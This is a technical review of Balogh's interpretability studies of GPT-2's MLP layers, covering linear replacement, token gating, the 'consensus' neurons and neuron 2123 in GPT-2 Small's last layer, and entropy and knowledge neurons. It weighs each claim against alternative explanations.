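In *Accelerating Large Language Models through Partially Linear Feed-Forward Network*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced GELU with a linear function in all of Falcon-7B's MLPs. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 75% to zero. Their substitute was probably a worse fit than Balogh's, because they linearised the activation function instead of fitting each MLP's output directly.

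Balogh then fine-tuned the version of GPT-2 Medium with four linear layers on Wikipedia text. Its perplexity ended 10.2% below the original model's, and he concludes that the four MLPs were "actively harmful". His own control makes that hard to accept, because most of the apparent gain from linearisation comes from fine-tuning on Wikipedia. With further training, the linear version reached 13.5% below the original, but ordinary fine-tuning with every MLP in place reached 14.8%. Only a version that learned to blend the MLPs with the linear maps did better, at 17.3%. Whipp saw the same effect in layer 1 of GPT-2 Small, where a fine-tuned linear map took perplexity 6.9 points below the original, but fine-tuning the original MLP for just as long took it 20.7 points below.

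### Token identity or context

To find out what a gate that works better than chance responds to, Balogh split the MLP's input into the token's stored embedding and "context", his term for everything that earlier layers and the current attention step had added. He then trained one gate on the full vector and one on each part.

He scored the gates by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a gate correctly ranks two positions picked at random, one from each class. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

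| Layer of GPT-2 Medium | Full vector | Context alone | Token alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.568 |
| 23 (last) | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.567 |

Even in layer 23, the gate gets only 61 pairs in 100 right. If the two classes' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the centres would be about 0.4 standard deviations apart, so the curves would mostly overlap. Larger gates, with up to 24,000 weights, did no better.

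If tokens came in two well-separated kinds that a gate could distinguish from the vector, the AUC would be close to 1. These values don't support that idea, but they don't refute it. A layer with two well-separated modes could still produce a low AUC, because the labels depend on which token happened to come next in the text, which the gate has no access to, and many labels depend on tiny differences near the median. Balogh also looked for groups without training a gate, by dividing the input vectors into 20 clusters in each of the three layers. Every cluster mixed positions that needed the MLP with positions that did not.

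Balogh concludes that the need for nonlinearity depends on context and that token identity adds essentially nothing. The first claim seems plausible for layer 23, but in the other two layers the gates differ by less than 0.01. What he calls context also includes whatever earlier MLPs computed from the token's own vector. He reports that it points partly away from the embedding, with a cosine of about −0.35, so it must carry some information about the token. He also reports a score of 0.607 in layer 23 for "Token Type", which he does not define. If this means a category such as part of speech, a coarse fact about the token predicts the need for the MLP about as well as context does.

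Balogh has a second argument that a token's identity does not reliably predict how much harm the linear map does. Being a function word, such as "the" or "of", had almost no correlation with the measured harm from using the linear map (0.002 in layer 1 and 0.05 in layer 23), although the gate had at first seemed to separate function words from content words. Balogh then listed 221 tokens for which the average harm in layer 12 was above 0.05 on one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that he found in other Wikipedia articles, only 47 exceeded that level, and for 40 the linear map did better than the MLP. In fiction, 22 of 100 exceeded it.

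This result counts against a fixed list of tokens that always need the MLP. It is weaker evidence that a token's identity is irrelevant, because a token needed only ten appearances to get on the list. If replacing the MLP did no damage in nine appearances and damage of 0.6 in the tenth, the average would be 0.06. A single unusual sentence could therefore put a token on the list, and that token would drop off on new text.

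### Dispensable nonlinearity without sorting

A linear map can replace a layer for many tokens even if the layer doesn't process those tokens differently from the rest. Suppose an MLP turns x into x + 0.1x², and most inputs lie between 0 and 1, with a few as high as 5. The map ŷ = x is off by at most 0.1 for most inputs, by 0.4 at x = 2 and by 2.5 at x = 5. A gate could send every input below 1 to the map with little error. But the MLP applies the same smooth formula to every input, so the division into two groups comes only from the added gate.

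Balogh's gate is likewise an addition to the model. It shows that GPT-2 can do without the nonlinearity at many positions in one layer, but it doesn't identify a component of GPT-2 that sorts tokens. As evidence of such a component, Balogh points to neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that he argues mark the tokens needing the nonlinearity.

Work on making larger models faster supports the practical side of his result. *Informed Routing in LLMs* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained routers for Llama models that choose whether to run an attention or MLP step for each token. Skipping a quarter of the computation raised perplexity from 7.33 to 20.76. Replacing the skipped steps with a narrow linear map raised the share of features that stayed very close to the originals from 7% to 22%. *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?* (Lin, Wan and Wang, 2026) allowed a small nonlinear network to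 run in place of each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B. The model bypassed 27% of its parameters and kept its average performance on seven benchmarks.

In both cases, the researchers installed the routers and rewarded them for avoiding the full computation. Such a router needs only a ranking and a cut-off, so it would work even if tokens varied continuously. The method in *Probe and Skip* (2026), for example, skips the MLP for tokens with a low score. The score combines a low-compute estimate of the size of the MLP's output with a measure of how informative the token is. There is also some doubt about how much the token's vector helps a router. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Glavas and colleagues that routers using this vector did not consistently choose layers better than learned vectors that were the same for every token.

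A model can learn to skip layers for individual tokens without being rewarded for it, at least when its architecture includes gates, which a dense model lacks. In *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026), gates trained together with the model learned to skip 20% of token-layer operations, even though training did not penalize computation.

Hu and colleagues' method for Falcon-7B suggests that the exceptions to a linear approximation may be particular neurons at each token rather than whole tokens. They found that about 65% of a neuron's pre-activations fall within about a fifth of its total range, and fitted a straight line to GELU over each neuron's usual range. At each token, a predictor identifies the neurons that fall outside their ranges, and the model recomputes only those with GELU. Different tokens may need GELU in different neurons, so the layer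 can depend on its nonlinearity at every token without the tokens dividing into ordinary and exceptional ones.

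## An apparent on-off switch in the last layer of GPT-2 Small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, published in March 2026, Balogh argues that the last MLP of GPT-2 Small processes each token in one of two ways. Seven of its 3,072 neurons fire on most tokens, and an eighth, neuron 2123, fires mainly when they do not. He interprets this to mean that a token needs little more than a linear step when the seven fire together, and receives the layer's full nonlinear processing when they do not fire.

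### Seven neurons that usually fire

Balogh ran the model on about 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and counted a neuron in the last MLP as firing when its output exceeded 0.1. He sorted the tokens by how many of seven neurons fired, so 7/7 means that all seven did. He calls these seven (2, 1245, 1831, 2361, 2460, 2600 and 2928) the consensus neurons.

| Consensus neurons firing | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 fires on | Average output norm |
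|---|---|---|---|
| 0/7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 |
| 1/7 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 156 |
| 2/7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 |
| 3/7 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102 |
| 4/7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 |
| 5/7 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82 |
| 6/7 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 |
| 7/7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 |

The output norm is the length of the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. Both the norm and the firing rate of neuron 2123 fall at every step.

Chance can't explain the pattern. On average, each consensus neuron fires on about 75% of tokens. If the seven fired independently, all of them would be silent on roughly 35 of the 500,000 tokens, but they were all silent on 11,358. The architecture alone doesn't produce the pattern either. In *Darkness Visible*, a follow-up on the same layer, Balogh (2026) repeated the count in a GPT-2 with random weights. The exception neuron's firing rate varied by less than 2 percentage points across the groups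 in that model, compared with about 94 points in the trained one.

Both comparisons show that training coordinated these neurons. They don't show whether the neurons have two distinct modes, because coordinated neurons' activations can also rise and fall together along a continuous scale.

### A single scale can produce the same table

Suppose every token has a score t, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Seven neurons each fire when t is above a threshold. The two lowest thresholds are −2.0 and −1.55, and the highest is 0.65. With suitable values in between, the thresholds divide the tokens into eight groups of the same sizes as in Balogh's table. An eighth neuron fires when t is below −1.21, which happens on 11.3% of tokens, the same share as for neuron 2123. It fires on every token in the lowest groups and on none in the highest. A little noise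 in each neuron would make that drop gradual.

This toy layer has no separate modes, since its tokens form a single cluster. Its groups are the same sizes as the real layer's because the thresholds determine those sizes. The gradient in Balogh's table therefore fits two kinds of token and one continuously varying kind equally well. The output norms look more like the second case, since they decline in smaller and smaller steps, with no sudden drop from a high level to a low one, and 39% of tokens have between two and five consensus neurons firing.

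The values of neuron 2123 itself could provide better evidence of two groups. In the follow-up, Balogh reports that the distribution of its output has two peaks, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. He puts the boundary between the groups at 1.0, where he finds few tokens, and 11.3% of tokens lie above it. This would satisfy the first condition for a discrete pathway, at least for one neuron.

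However, this is hard to reconcile with the original paper, where neuron 2123 also fires on 11.3% of tokens, but with a threshold of 0.1. If the neuron's output were near 0.3 on most tokens, it would have counted as firing on them there too. The follow-up does use a different general rule, which counts a neuron as firing when the absolute value of its output exceeds 0.1, and this puts neuron 2123 at 70.9% of tokens. But GELU never goes below about −0.17, so negative outputs can't account for a peak at 0.3, even in absolute value.

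The new rule also changes which tokens fall into each group. The share of tokens at 0/7 drops from 2.3% to 0.1%, or 206 out of 204,800. Balogh reports that the neurons keep firing together under thresholds from 0.01 to 1.0, so the association is fairly robust, but the set of tokens that count as exceptions is less robust.

### How exclusive the neurons are

Balogh's headline figure is that neuron 2123 and the consensus neurons are 93% to 98% mutually exclusive, with 95.7% for neuron 2. Most of this apparent switching follows from how rarely neuron 2123 fires. It is silent on 88.7% of tokens and can't overlap with any other neuron there. Two unrelated neurons with the same firing rates as neurons 2123 and 2 would be about 89% mutually exclusive.

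The consensus neurons tend to fire less when neuron 2123 fires, but they are not mutually exclusive with it. From the counts in Balogh's table, an average of 2.1 of the seven consensus neurons fire when neuron 2123 fires, compared with 5.6 when it doesn't. Neuron 2 also fires on about a third of the tokens where neuron 2123 fires, and at least three consensus neurons are active on a third of them.

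### Predicting which tokens need the nonlinearity

If the layer acts as a binary switch, knowing which neurons are on should help identify which tokens need nonlinear processing. Balogh tested this with eight neurons, chosen because their firing rates differed most between tokens with different nonlinear residuals. Of these, only neuron 2600 is also a consensus neuron. He labelled the 25% of tokens with the largest residuals as needing the nonlinearity and trained a classifier to predict the label.

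The classifier was right on 79.2% of tokens when given only the on-off state of each neuron, and on 78.8% when given the exact activations. Always answering "no" would be right on 75%, so the on-off states eliminate only about a sixth of the errors. Balogh concludes that reducing the neurons to on and off loses essentially nothing, but the similar scores are weak evidence that the decision is binary, because neither version does much better than always answering "no". A small decision tree did slightly better, at 80.7% compared with 74.7% for always giving the most common answer.

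The exact activations did clearly better than the on-off states when Balogh predicted a quantity instead of a label, explaining 36% of the variation in the MLP's output norm compared with 22%. He takes this to mean that the decision to process a token is binary and the amount of processing is continuous. A simpler explanation is that processing varies only in amount, and the apparent binary decision comes from dividing the tokens at the 75th percentile.

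Balogh's other argument for discrete processing is the poor polynomial fit described earlier. To check that this result did not depend on his settings, he fitted cubic polynomials in layer 9 to between 10 and 100 summary dimensions of the input, with four strengths of regularisation. They explained between 2.8% and 4.3% of the variance.

A full cubic polynomial in 768 variables has about 76 million terms, far more than 100,000 tokens can determine, so the input had to be summarized. But if the MLP's output depends on many directions that the summary omits, a low score could result from either abrupt switching or smooth curves along those directions.

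Balogh also used five clustering methods to look for groups of tokens that might each follow a simple polynomial, and found none. This counts somewhat against the idea of pathways, because such a search should reveal two modes if the map within each is fairly simple. He interprets the failure as evidence that the decision is too intricate for clustering to recover, but it could also mean that there are no separate modes. The one exception was paragraph breaks, where a low-degree polynomial fits the residual well. They all trigger the same response, so they may be the closest thing in the layer to a class of tokens with its own processing, though a very narrow one.

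### Removing the MLP from one group at a time

Balogh tested whether the groups affect the model's predictions by setting the MLP's output to zero for the tokens at each consensus level and measuring the change in perplexity. Perplexity rose by 43.3% at 0/7 and 10.1% at 7/7, which he describes as a fourfold difference in the layer's importance.

Losses can be added across groups of tokens, unlike percentage changes in perplexity. A 43.3% rise in perplexity is a rise of ln(1.433), or 0.36, in the average loss. Multiplying each group's rise in average loss by its number of tokens gives the group's share of the MLP's total benefit. The calculation is exact here because no attention follows the last MLP, so removing its output at one token affects only the prediction made at that token.

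| Consensus neurons firing | Perplexity with MLP | Rise without MLP | Rise in loss | Share of total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/7 | 5.4 | 43.3% | 0.36 | 5% |
| 1/7 | 7.3 | 32.6% | 0.28 | 7% |
| 2/7 | 12.2 | 31.6% | 0.27 | 7% |
| 3/7 | 20.3 | 26.7% | 0.24 | 8% |
| 4/7 | 19.5 | 19.1% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 5/7 | 39.1 | 17.6% | 0.16 | 20% |
| 6/7 | 49.3 | 14.7% | 0.14 | 26% |
| 7/7 | 39.5 | 10.1% | 0.10 | 16% |

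The MLP helps more per token when the consensus neurons are inactive, but about 60% of its total benefit comes from tokens where at least five of the seven are active. Tokens where none are active account for only 5%. If the layer had an exceptional path for difficult tokens and a default path that did almost nothing, most of the benefit should come from the difficult tokens.

Balogh nevertheless describes the MLP's contribution at high consensus as noise and suggests skipping it there, because at 7/7 the average probability of the correct token is only 0.85 times what it would be without the MLP. This is compatible with the rise in perplexity when he removes the MLP. Suppose the probabilities of two correct tokens are 0.90 and 0.01 without the MLP, and 0.80 and 0.02 with it. The MLP lowers their average probability from 0.455 to 0.41, but it also lowers the average loss from 2.36 to 2.07,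 because the change from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the loss more than the change from 0.90 to 0.80 increases it.

The model was trained to minimise loss, so loss is the more relevant measure of whether the MLP is useful. By that measure, skipping the MLP for all tokens at 7/7 would raise the model's overall perplexity by about 2.5%. The saved computation may justify this modest increase, but the MLP's output on these tokens does improve the model's predictions.

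Balogh also measured how much the MLP changes the full set of next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence falls from 0.414 at 0/7 agreement to 0.206 at 6/7, then rises slightly to 0.212 at 7/7. The MLP still changes the distribution about half as much on the tokens with the most agreement as on those with the least, which again suggests a difference of degree.

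Another limitation for Balogh's argument is that the removal test sets the MLP's output to zero, which removes the linear part of its work along with the nonlinear part. The test therefore doesn't show that tokens at 0/7 need the nonlinearity more. A more direct test would replace the MLP with a linear map fitted to each group. If the processing differs, a map fitted to one group should also fail on the others.

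With the MLP in place, the model's perplexity in predicting the next token is lowest after tokens at 0/7, at 5.4, and much higher after those at 7/7, at 39.5. This is also surprising, because Balogh suggests that the consensus breaks down when a token has several plausible meanings. He attributes the low perplexity at 0/7 to the group consisting of function words, such as "a", "the" and "to", with predictable continuations. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since almost any noun can follow "the".

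### Zeroing neuron 2123 and forcing it on

Balogh tested whether neuron 2123 controls processing by changing its output. Setting the output to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1% at every consensus level. Clamping the neuron on for tokens where the consensus neurons agreed had no measurable effect either. If it were a control neuron, forcing it on should have moved those tokens into the exceptional mode and made the model's predictions for them worse. The neuron is therefore an indicator, and Balogh accepts that it is "diagnostic, not causal", comparing it to a display that shows the result of a vote.

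The structure of an MLP makes any other result unlikely. All 3,072 neurons compute their values in parallel from the same input x, so changing neuron 2123 can't turn any other neuron in the layer on or off. It only changes how much of one fixed vector, the neuron's column in W_out, is added to the output. Because this is the last layer, only the final normalisation and the matrix that produces the scores come afterwards. Neuron 2123 could have been important for predictions, but it couldn't have switched this MLP from one mode to another.

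The same applies to each of the seven consensus neurons. Anything that sorts tokens for this MLP must work by changing x, so it must lie in the last layer's attention step or in an earlier layer. Zeroing neurons inside the MLP can't test for such sorting, but researchers could patch parts of a 7/7 token's input into the input of a 0/7 token and check whether the MLP then treats the 0/7 token like a 7/7 token.

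Self-repair is not a plausible explanation for the null result, since no later head or MLP exists to compensate, although the final normalisation can still adjust the scale. Redundancy within the layer is a more serious possibility, because other neurons with similar output vectors might make neuron 2123 dispensable. Balogh addressed this in the follow-up by removing neuron 2123 together with four neurons that almost always fire with it. Perplexity rose by 0.2% overall, from 31.79 to 31.86. It rose by 2.4% on tokens with low consensus and fell by 0.4% on those with high consensus. Removing the five neurons has some effect on the tokens where they are most active, but far less than removing the whole MLP.

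### A possible role in regulating confidence

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an independent study, had already singled out neuron 2123 for a different reason. It lists the neuron among six "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. These neurons' output vectors are large but point almost entirely in directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero, so the neurons barely change any token's score directly. They do change the length of the residual stream, which affects the final normalisation.

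For example, suppose the useful part of the residual stream has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The total length rises from 3 to 5. Normalisation brings the total back to the standard length, so the useful part shrinks to 60% of what it would have been without the neuron. A lead of 5 between the top two scores becomes a lead of 3, and the odds between those tokens fall from about 148 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

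Stolfo and colleagues tested this by fixing each neuron at its average value, first letting the normalisation respond and then holding its scale constant. For the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, about 80% of the effect on loss came through the normalisation. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, holding the scale constant made no significant difference. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had earlier found that raising the activation of an entropy neuron greatly increases the normalisation scale but largely preserves the order of the predictions.

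This could also explain part of Balogh's table. A neuron that writes a long vector in directions that barely affect the final matrix's output would raise the MLP's output norm when it fires without changing the prediction much. The rise in the norm from 70 to 194 may therefore exaggerate how much more the MLP contributes to the prediction for tokens at 0/7. This effect can't explain the whole table, because removing the MLP also harms predictions more for those tokens.

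Entropy neurons can also raise the loss on some tokens and reduce it on others, because lower confidence increases the loss when the model is right and decreases it when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute size of the change in loss, whereas Balogh measured the change in perplexity, where rises and falls cancel. Neuron 2123 could therefore alter many predictions but barely change perplexity. It would then have more influence than Balogh's result suggests, but by regulating confidence rather than switching between pathways.

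The size of this influence is uncertain. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports substantial changes in loss after holding the three strongest neurons of this type in GPT-2 Small at their average values. But in Stolfo and colleagues' experiments on repeated text, neuron 2378 had by far the largest effect. Preventing it from rising above its usual level reduced the entropy of the predictions (how spread out they are) by up to 70%. Doing the same to neuron 2123 raised entropy slightly, so its activity was making the model slightly more confident on this text.

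Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The average activation of neuron 2123 changed substantially on the copy. When they made one attention head in layer 5 attend only to the first token, so that it could no longer use information from the earlier passage, the neuron's activation dropped. In repeated text, at least, an earlier head therefore helps determine whether neuron 2123 is active. This fits the low perplexity at 0/7, because the next token is easy to predict in repeated text. WikiText articles often repeat names and phrases, but nobody has checked how many of the 0/7 tokens occur in such repetitions.

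### Which conditions the layer meets

The evidence only partly supports the condition that tokens separate into groups. The consensus neurons vary together much more than expected by chance, but the groups have no sharp boundaries between them. Two clear peaks in the output of neuron 2123 would strengthen the case if the conflict between the two papers could be explained.

The evidence doesn't prove that the MLP applies different functions to different groups of tokens. Its output is larger and more useful per token at 0/7, but a single smooth function could produce both effects, as in the earlier example of x + 0.1x².

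Neuron 2123 doesn't meet the condition that a component decides which group a token belongs to. The condition that performance depends on the sorting also lacks support. Balogh overrode only the indicator, and perplexity barely changed. Removing the whole MLP shows where the layer helps most, but it doesn't show what happens when a token is sent down the wrong path.

A learned and fairly strong association remains. The number of active consensus neurons predicts how much the last MLP will change a token's representation, and neuron 2123 is a convenient summary of that number.

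### The other layers

Balogh repeated the search in all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, again with 500,000 tokens. He looked for an exception neuron like 2123 and for consensus neurons that oppose it. The last column gives the average length of the nonlinear residual.

| Layer | Exception neuron (share of tokens) | Consensus neurons | Exclusivity | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2053 (9%) | 1 | 94% | 10.9 |
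| 1–3 | none | none | – | 8.2 to 11.7 |
| 4–6 | none | none | – | 11.9 to 16.0 |
| 7 | 1990 (8%) | 1 | 99% | 19.2 |
| 8 | 589 (27%) | 3 | about 85% | 22.8 |
| 9 | 1999 (15%) | none | – | 28.1 |
| 10 | 1858 (20%) | 3 | about 85% | 35.9 |
| 11 | 2123 (10%) | 7 | 93–98% | 44.1 |

Layers 4 to 6 show no such structure. In layers 1 to 3, Balogh found only what he calls gateway neurons. To find them, he recorded which of eight neurons fired for each token and listed the 20 patterns most typical of tokens he classed as barely nonlinear. A gateway neuron is one that fires in most of those patterns.

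Layer 11 also has a gateway, neuron 2821. The pattern in which it alone fires is 41 times as common among barely nonlinear tokens as among those he classes as linear, and it occurs on words such as "a", "and" and "is". When neuron 2600 also fires, the typical words are "he", "she" and "it". But "a", "the" and "to" are also among the most common tokens on which neuron 2123 fires. The same word can therefore have very different patterns in different contexts, so the patterns don't assign each word to one type of processing.

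The evidence is patchy for Balogh's view that the layers progress from simple gateways, through a diffuse middle, to full routing in the late layers. He counts layer 9 among the layers with consensus structure, although the table lists no consensus neurons for it. In layers 0 and 7, the "consensus" is a single neuron. The exclusivity figures aren't comparable across layers, because an exception neuron that fires on 8% of tokens has less opportunity to overlap with others than one that fires on 27%.

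The length of a residual also depends on the size of the MLP's output, so the growing residuals don't show that later layers are more nonlinear. In Whipp's measurements, which account for output size, a linear map fits layer 11 much better than layer 8, even though Balogh's average residual is almost twice as large in layer 11.

Balogh's follow-up reaches a different conclusion about the earlier layers, reporting that only the last layer has a legible structure. He used an automatic search for groups of neurons that fire together. However, the same search also missed the known neurons in the last layer (layer 11). The greatest overlap in firing among the neurons it selected there was 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.998 for the known ones. The search therefore can't establish that the earlier layers have no such groups.

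### Larger models and the question of capacity

Balogh also looked for the switch in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, using 200,000 tokens for each, and did not find it. However, he tested the neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 in one model has no special relationship to neuron 2123 in another, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the layer's output unchanged.

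The results confirm that these were the wrong neurons. On about 58% of tokens in both models, none of the seven supposed consensus neurons fired, whereas the real ones in GPT-2 Small usually fire. Balogh's table for GPT-2 Medium also covers layer 11, which is in the middle of that model's 24 layers. Neuron 2123 fired there on about 2% of tokens, regardless of how many of the others fired.

These tests are more useful as a control with arbitrary neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, the output norm stayed between 25 and 28 across the groups, which supports the view that the pattern in GPT-2 Small is specific to the neurons Balogh found. But in the last layer of GPT-2 Large, arbitrary neurons produced a mild gradient. As the number of active "consensus" neurons rose from zero to three, the firing rate of neuron 2123 rose from 1.6% to 10.1% and the output norm rose from 40.8 to 47.0. This gradient runs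 in the opposite direction to the one in GPT-2 Small, and the norm changes much less, but a steady gradient across such groups can evidently appear without a switch.

Balogh suggests that limited capacity might explain why a small model would have a switch and larger ones would not. An MLP with only 3,072 neurons might have to make sharp on-off decisions, while the 4,096 neurons per layer in GPT-2 Medium and the 5,120 in GPT-2 Large could allow smoother solutions. He calls this the most important alternative explanation for his findings, because it would make binary routing a form of compression in small models rather than a general way of organising computation. He proposes testing whether the pattern is stronger in narrower models and whether it returns when larger ones are pruned.

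The hypothesis is reasonable, but it explains a difference that Balogh hasn't established. He would first have to search GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large for their own usually active neurons and for any neuron that fires when those are inactive. In the follow-up, he predicts that such a structure will appear in the last layer of both models, but he doesn't test this either.

No independent group appears to have replicated the consensus pattern. In the follow-up, Balogh applied the same criteria to 512,000 tokens and found the same seven neurons, but he used the same model and the same collection of Wikipedia articles. It is unknown whether the neurons behave this way on dialogue or computer code.

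## A neuron-by-neuron account of the same layer

The last MLP of GPT-2 Small could contain an organised set of neurons for unusual tokens, even though neuron 2123 doesn't switch the layer between modes. In his follow-up, *Darkness Visible* (April 2026), Balogh argues that it does. He names 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, sorts them into four groups, and describes the result as a routing program that a person can read.

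### Splitting the output into groups

Write h for the 3,072 values that come out of GELU. Each group g has a mask m_g, a list with a 1 for every neuron in the group and a 0 for every other neuron. Multiplying h by the mask, entry by entry (⊙), keeps only that group's values. The layer's output is then

MLP(x) = Σ_g W_out (m_g ⊙ h) + b_out

where Σ_g adds up the groups. Every neuron belongs to exactly one group, so the total matches the original output apart from rounding.

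The match guarantees that the account omits nothing, but it is not evidence for these particular groups. Splitting the layer into odd- and even-numbered neurons would give an equally exact sum, so the evidence for a grouping has to come from what the groups do. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) also relies on neurons' contributions adding up to the MLP's output. In the layer before this one, the ten most important neurons together partly reproduce the MLP's effect on a task about years.

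| Group | Neurons | Balogh's description | Change in perplexity when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | shift the prediction toward function words | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | suppress wrong candidates | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | detect structural boundaries | −0.3% |
| All twenty above | 20 | the "exception handler" | +2.1% |
| Consensus neurons | 7 | each monitor one property of ordinary text | – |
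| Others | 3,045 | adjust the prediction to the context | – |

The core consists of neuron 2123 and the four neurons that almost always fire with it. The consensus neurons are the seven from the first paper, and Balogh now labels each one. For example, he associates neuron 2 with continuing a clause, because it fires on "and" and "but" in mid-clause and does not fire at clause boundaries. He associates neuron 2600 with concrete reference, because it fires on dates, names and dollar signs but rarely on "natural" or "social". In the follow-up, each of the seven fires on 79% to 91% of tokens, so the tokens where a neuron does not fire are more informative than those where it does. In the first paper, Balogh cautioned that labels like these were after-the-fact descriptions without independent validation.

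### A large output with a small effect

On exception tokens, the core accounts for 54% of the MLP's output norm, yet removing it raises perplexity by only 0.2%. A vector's length is a poor guide to its effect on the prediction. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every token's score doesn't change the prediction. As an entropy neuron, neuron 2123 also writes almost entirely in directions that the final matrix maps close to zero. Stolfo and colleagues found only about a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

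The small average also conceals opposite effects, since removing the core hurts predictions at low consensus and slightly improves them at high consensus.

The differentiators include neurons 584 and 2378, which are also on Stolfo and colleagues' list of entropy neurons, so Balogh's description of them as suppressing wrong candidates is probably too narrow. Stolfo and colleagues held neuron 2378 at or below its average value and compared the loss on individual tokens. The neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right, but it prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

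The groups' outputs add up exactly, but the effects of removing them do not. Removing all twenty neurons raises perplexity by 2.1%, whereas compounding the changes from removing each of the three groups separately would give a rise of 1.2%. Normalisation and softmax come after the sum, so the effect of removing one group depends on which others remain. The rise in perplexity from removing a group therefore doesn't measure its share of the layer's work.

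The twenty neurons make up less than 1% of the layer, but removing them raises the loss about 13% as much as removing the whole MLP did in the first paper. Most of the MLP's benefit remains without them. To show that they form a unit, Balogh would need a control that removes other influential neurons and does equal damage. Perplexity also improved slightly without the specialists, which is a further complication.

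### From "moon" to "the" and back

For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", Balogh adds the groups' outputs one group at a time and records the model's prediction at each stage. Before the MLP, the model predicts "moon". The core shifts the prediction toward "the", and the differentiators then make some wrong candidates less likely. Adding the unnamed neurons returns the prediction to "moon", with the remaining probability spread differently over the alternatives. Ten of twelve prompts followed this pattern. In the other two, the next token began a word that the model splits into several tokens.

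The layer adds all its neurons' outputs at once, so these stages are not steps in the model's computation. Whether they appear also depends on the order of addition. Suppose "moon" has a score of 5 and "the" has 4. The core adds 2 to the score of "the", and the unnamed neurons subtract 3. In Balogh's order, the score of "the" goes from 4 to 6 and then to 3, so "moon" loses the lead and regains it. In the reverse order, it goes from 4 to 1 and then to 3, so "moon" leads throughout.

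In either order, the core, which is the part of the program Balogh can read, favours "the" and so pushes the prediction away from the right answer. The unnamed neurons, which he calls opaque, counteract the core and restore the right answer.

### Whether the layer stores facts

The word "moon" was already the leading candidate before the last MLP acted. Balogh argues from cases like this that the layer amplifies or suppresses facts that attention has already supplied, rather than storing them. This goes against a large body of research, which *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) traces to work by Geva and colleagues in 2021 and 2022 that described MLPs as storing knowledge in key-value pairs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of how such storage could work. One neuron responds to the combination of "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", and its output weights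 add "in San Francisco" to the token's vector.

Balogh mainly argues against the idea of "knowledge neurons", a term Dai and colleagues introduced in 2022 for neurons linked to particular facts. Integrated gradients, the method used to identify them, raises neurons' activations in small steps from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds to each neuron along the way.

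Balogh applied the method to the last layer on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them were among his 27 named neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. As he acknowledges, chance is a lenient baseline. Both the method and his program select influential neurons, so some overlap would occur even if neither had anything to do with facts. He puts more weight on the same neurons recurring across different facts, which suggests that they aren't specific to any one fact.

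He then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the correct answer rose by between 0.3 and 24.3 percentage points in 17 prompts, fell by 2.1 points in one, and hardly changed in the other two. On average, it rose by 8 points. If these neurons had supplied the facts, removing them should have made the correct answers less likely. They may instead regulate confidence, since removing neurons that make the model less confident raises the probability of answers that were already likely. The result may also depend on how Balogh ranked the neurons. A ranking by the size of the attribution, whatever its sign, would include neurons that lower the probability of the correct answer, and these are not knowledge neurons in the original sense.

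In the last of the three experiments, Balogh copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from a prompt about one country's capital into a prompt about another's. None of the five pairs showed a transfer, and the probability of the first country's capital changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Because the sample was so small, he treats the result as an illustration. Capitals were also an unpromising choice, because when he tried to extract the answers to 160 factual prompts from the layer, the correct answer reached the top ten for 18 of them but for none of the 15 about capitals. If the layer doesn't contain these facts, copying its activations can't transfer them, and the failure is little evidence about whether other layers contain them.

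Evidence for storage in MLPs comes from a different place in the model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) recorded neurons in Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of an entity's name, over several prompts, and selected the neuron that responded most consistently to each entity. Suppressing these neurons specifically impaired recall about the matching entity. Activating a single one was often enough to make the model recall facts about its entity. The comparisons included neurons selected for other entities. These experiments address both necessity and sufficiency, which Balogh's knockout and transplant do not establish for his account.

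Both findings could be true. A model might retrieve facts in MLPs at the position of a name, carry them forward through attention, and adjust its confidence in the last layer. Balogh's measurements are consistent with this. In his layer-by-layer readings, "moon" overtakes "planet" at the MLP of layer 10, so attention alone probably did not supply the answer. His readings also suggest that the last layer rarely determines the prediction. Using a readout with a learned correction for each layer, he found that the model's top choice was correct on 37.3% of tokens after layer 10 and 39.0% after layer 11.

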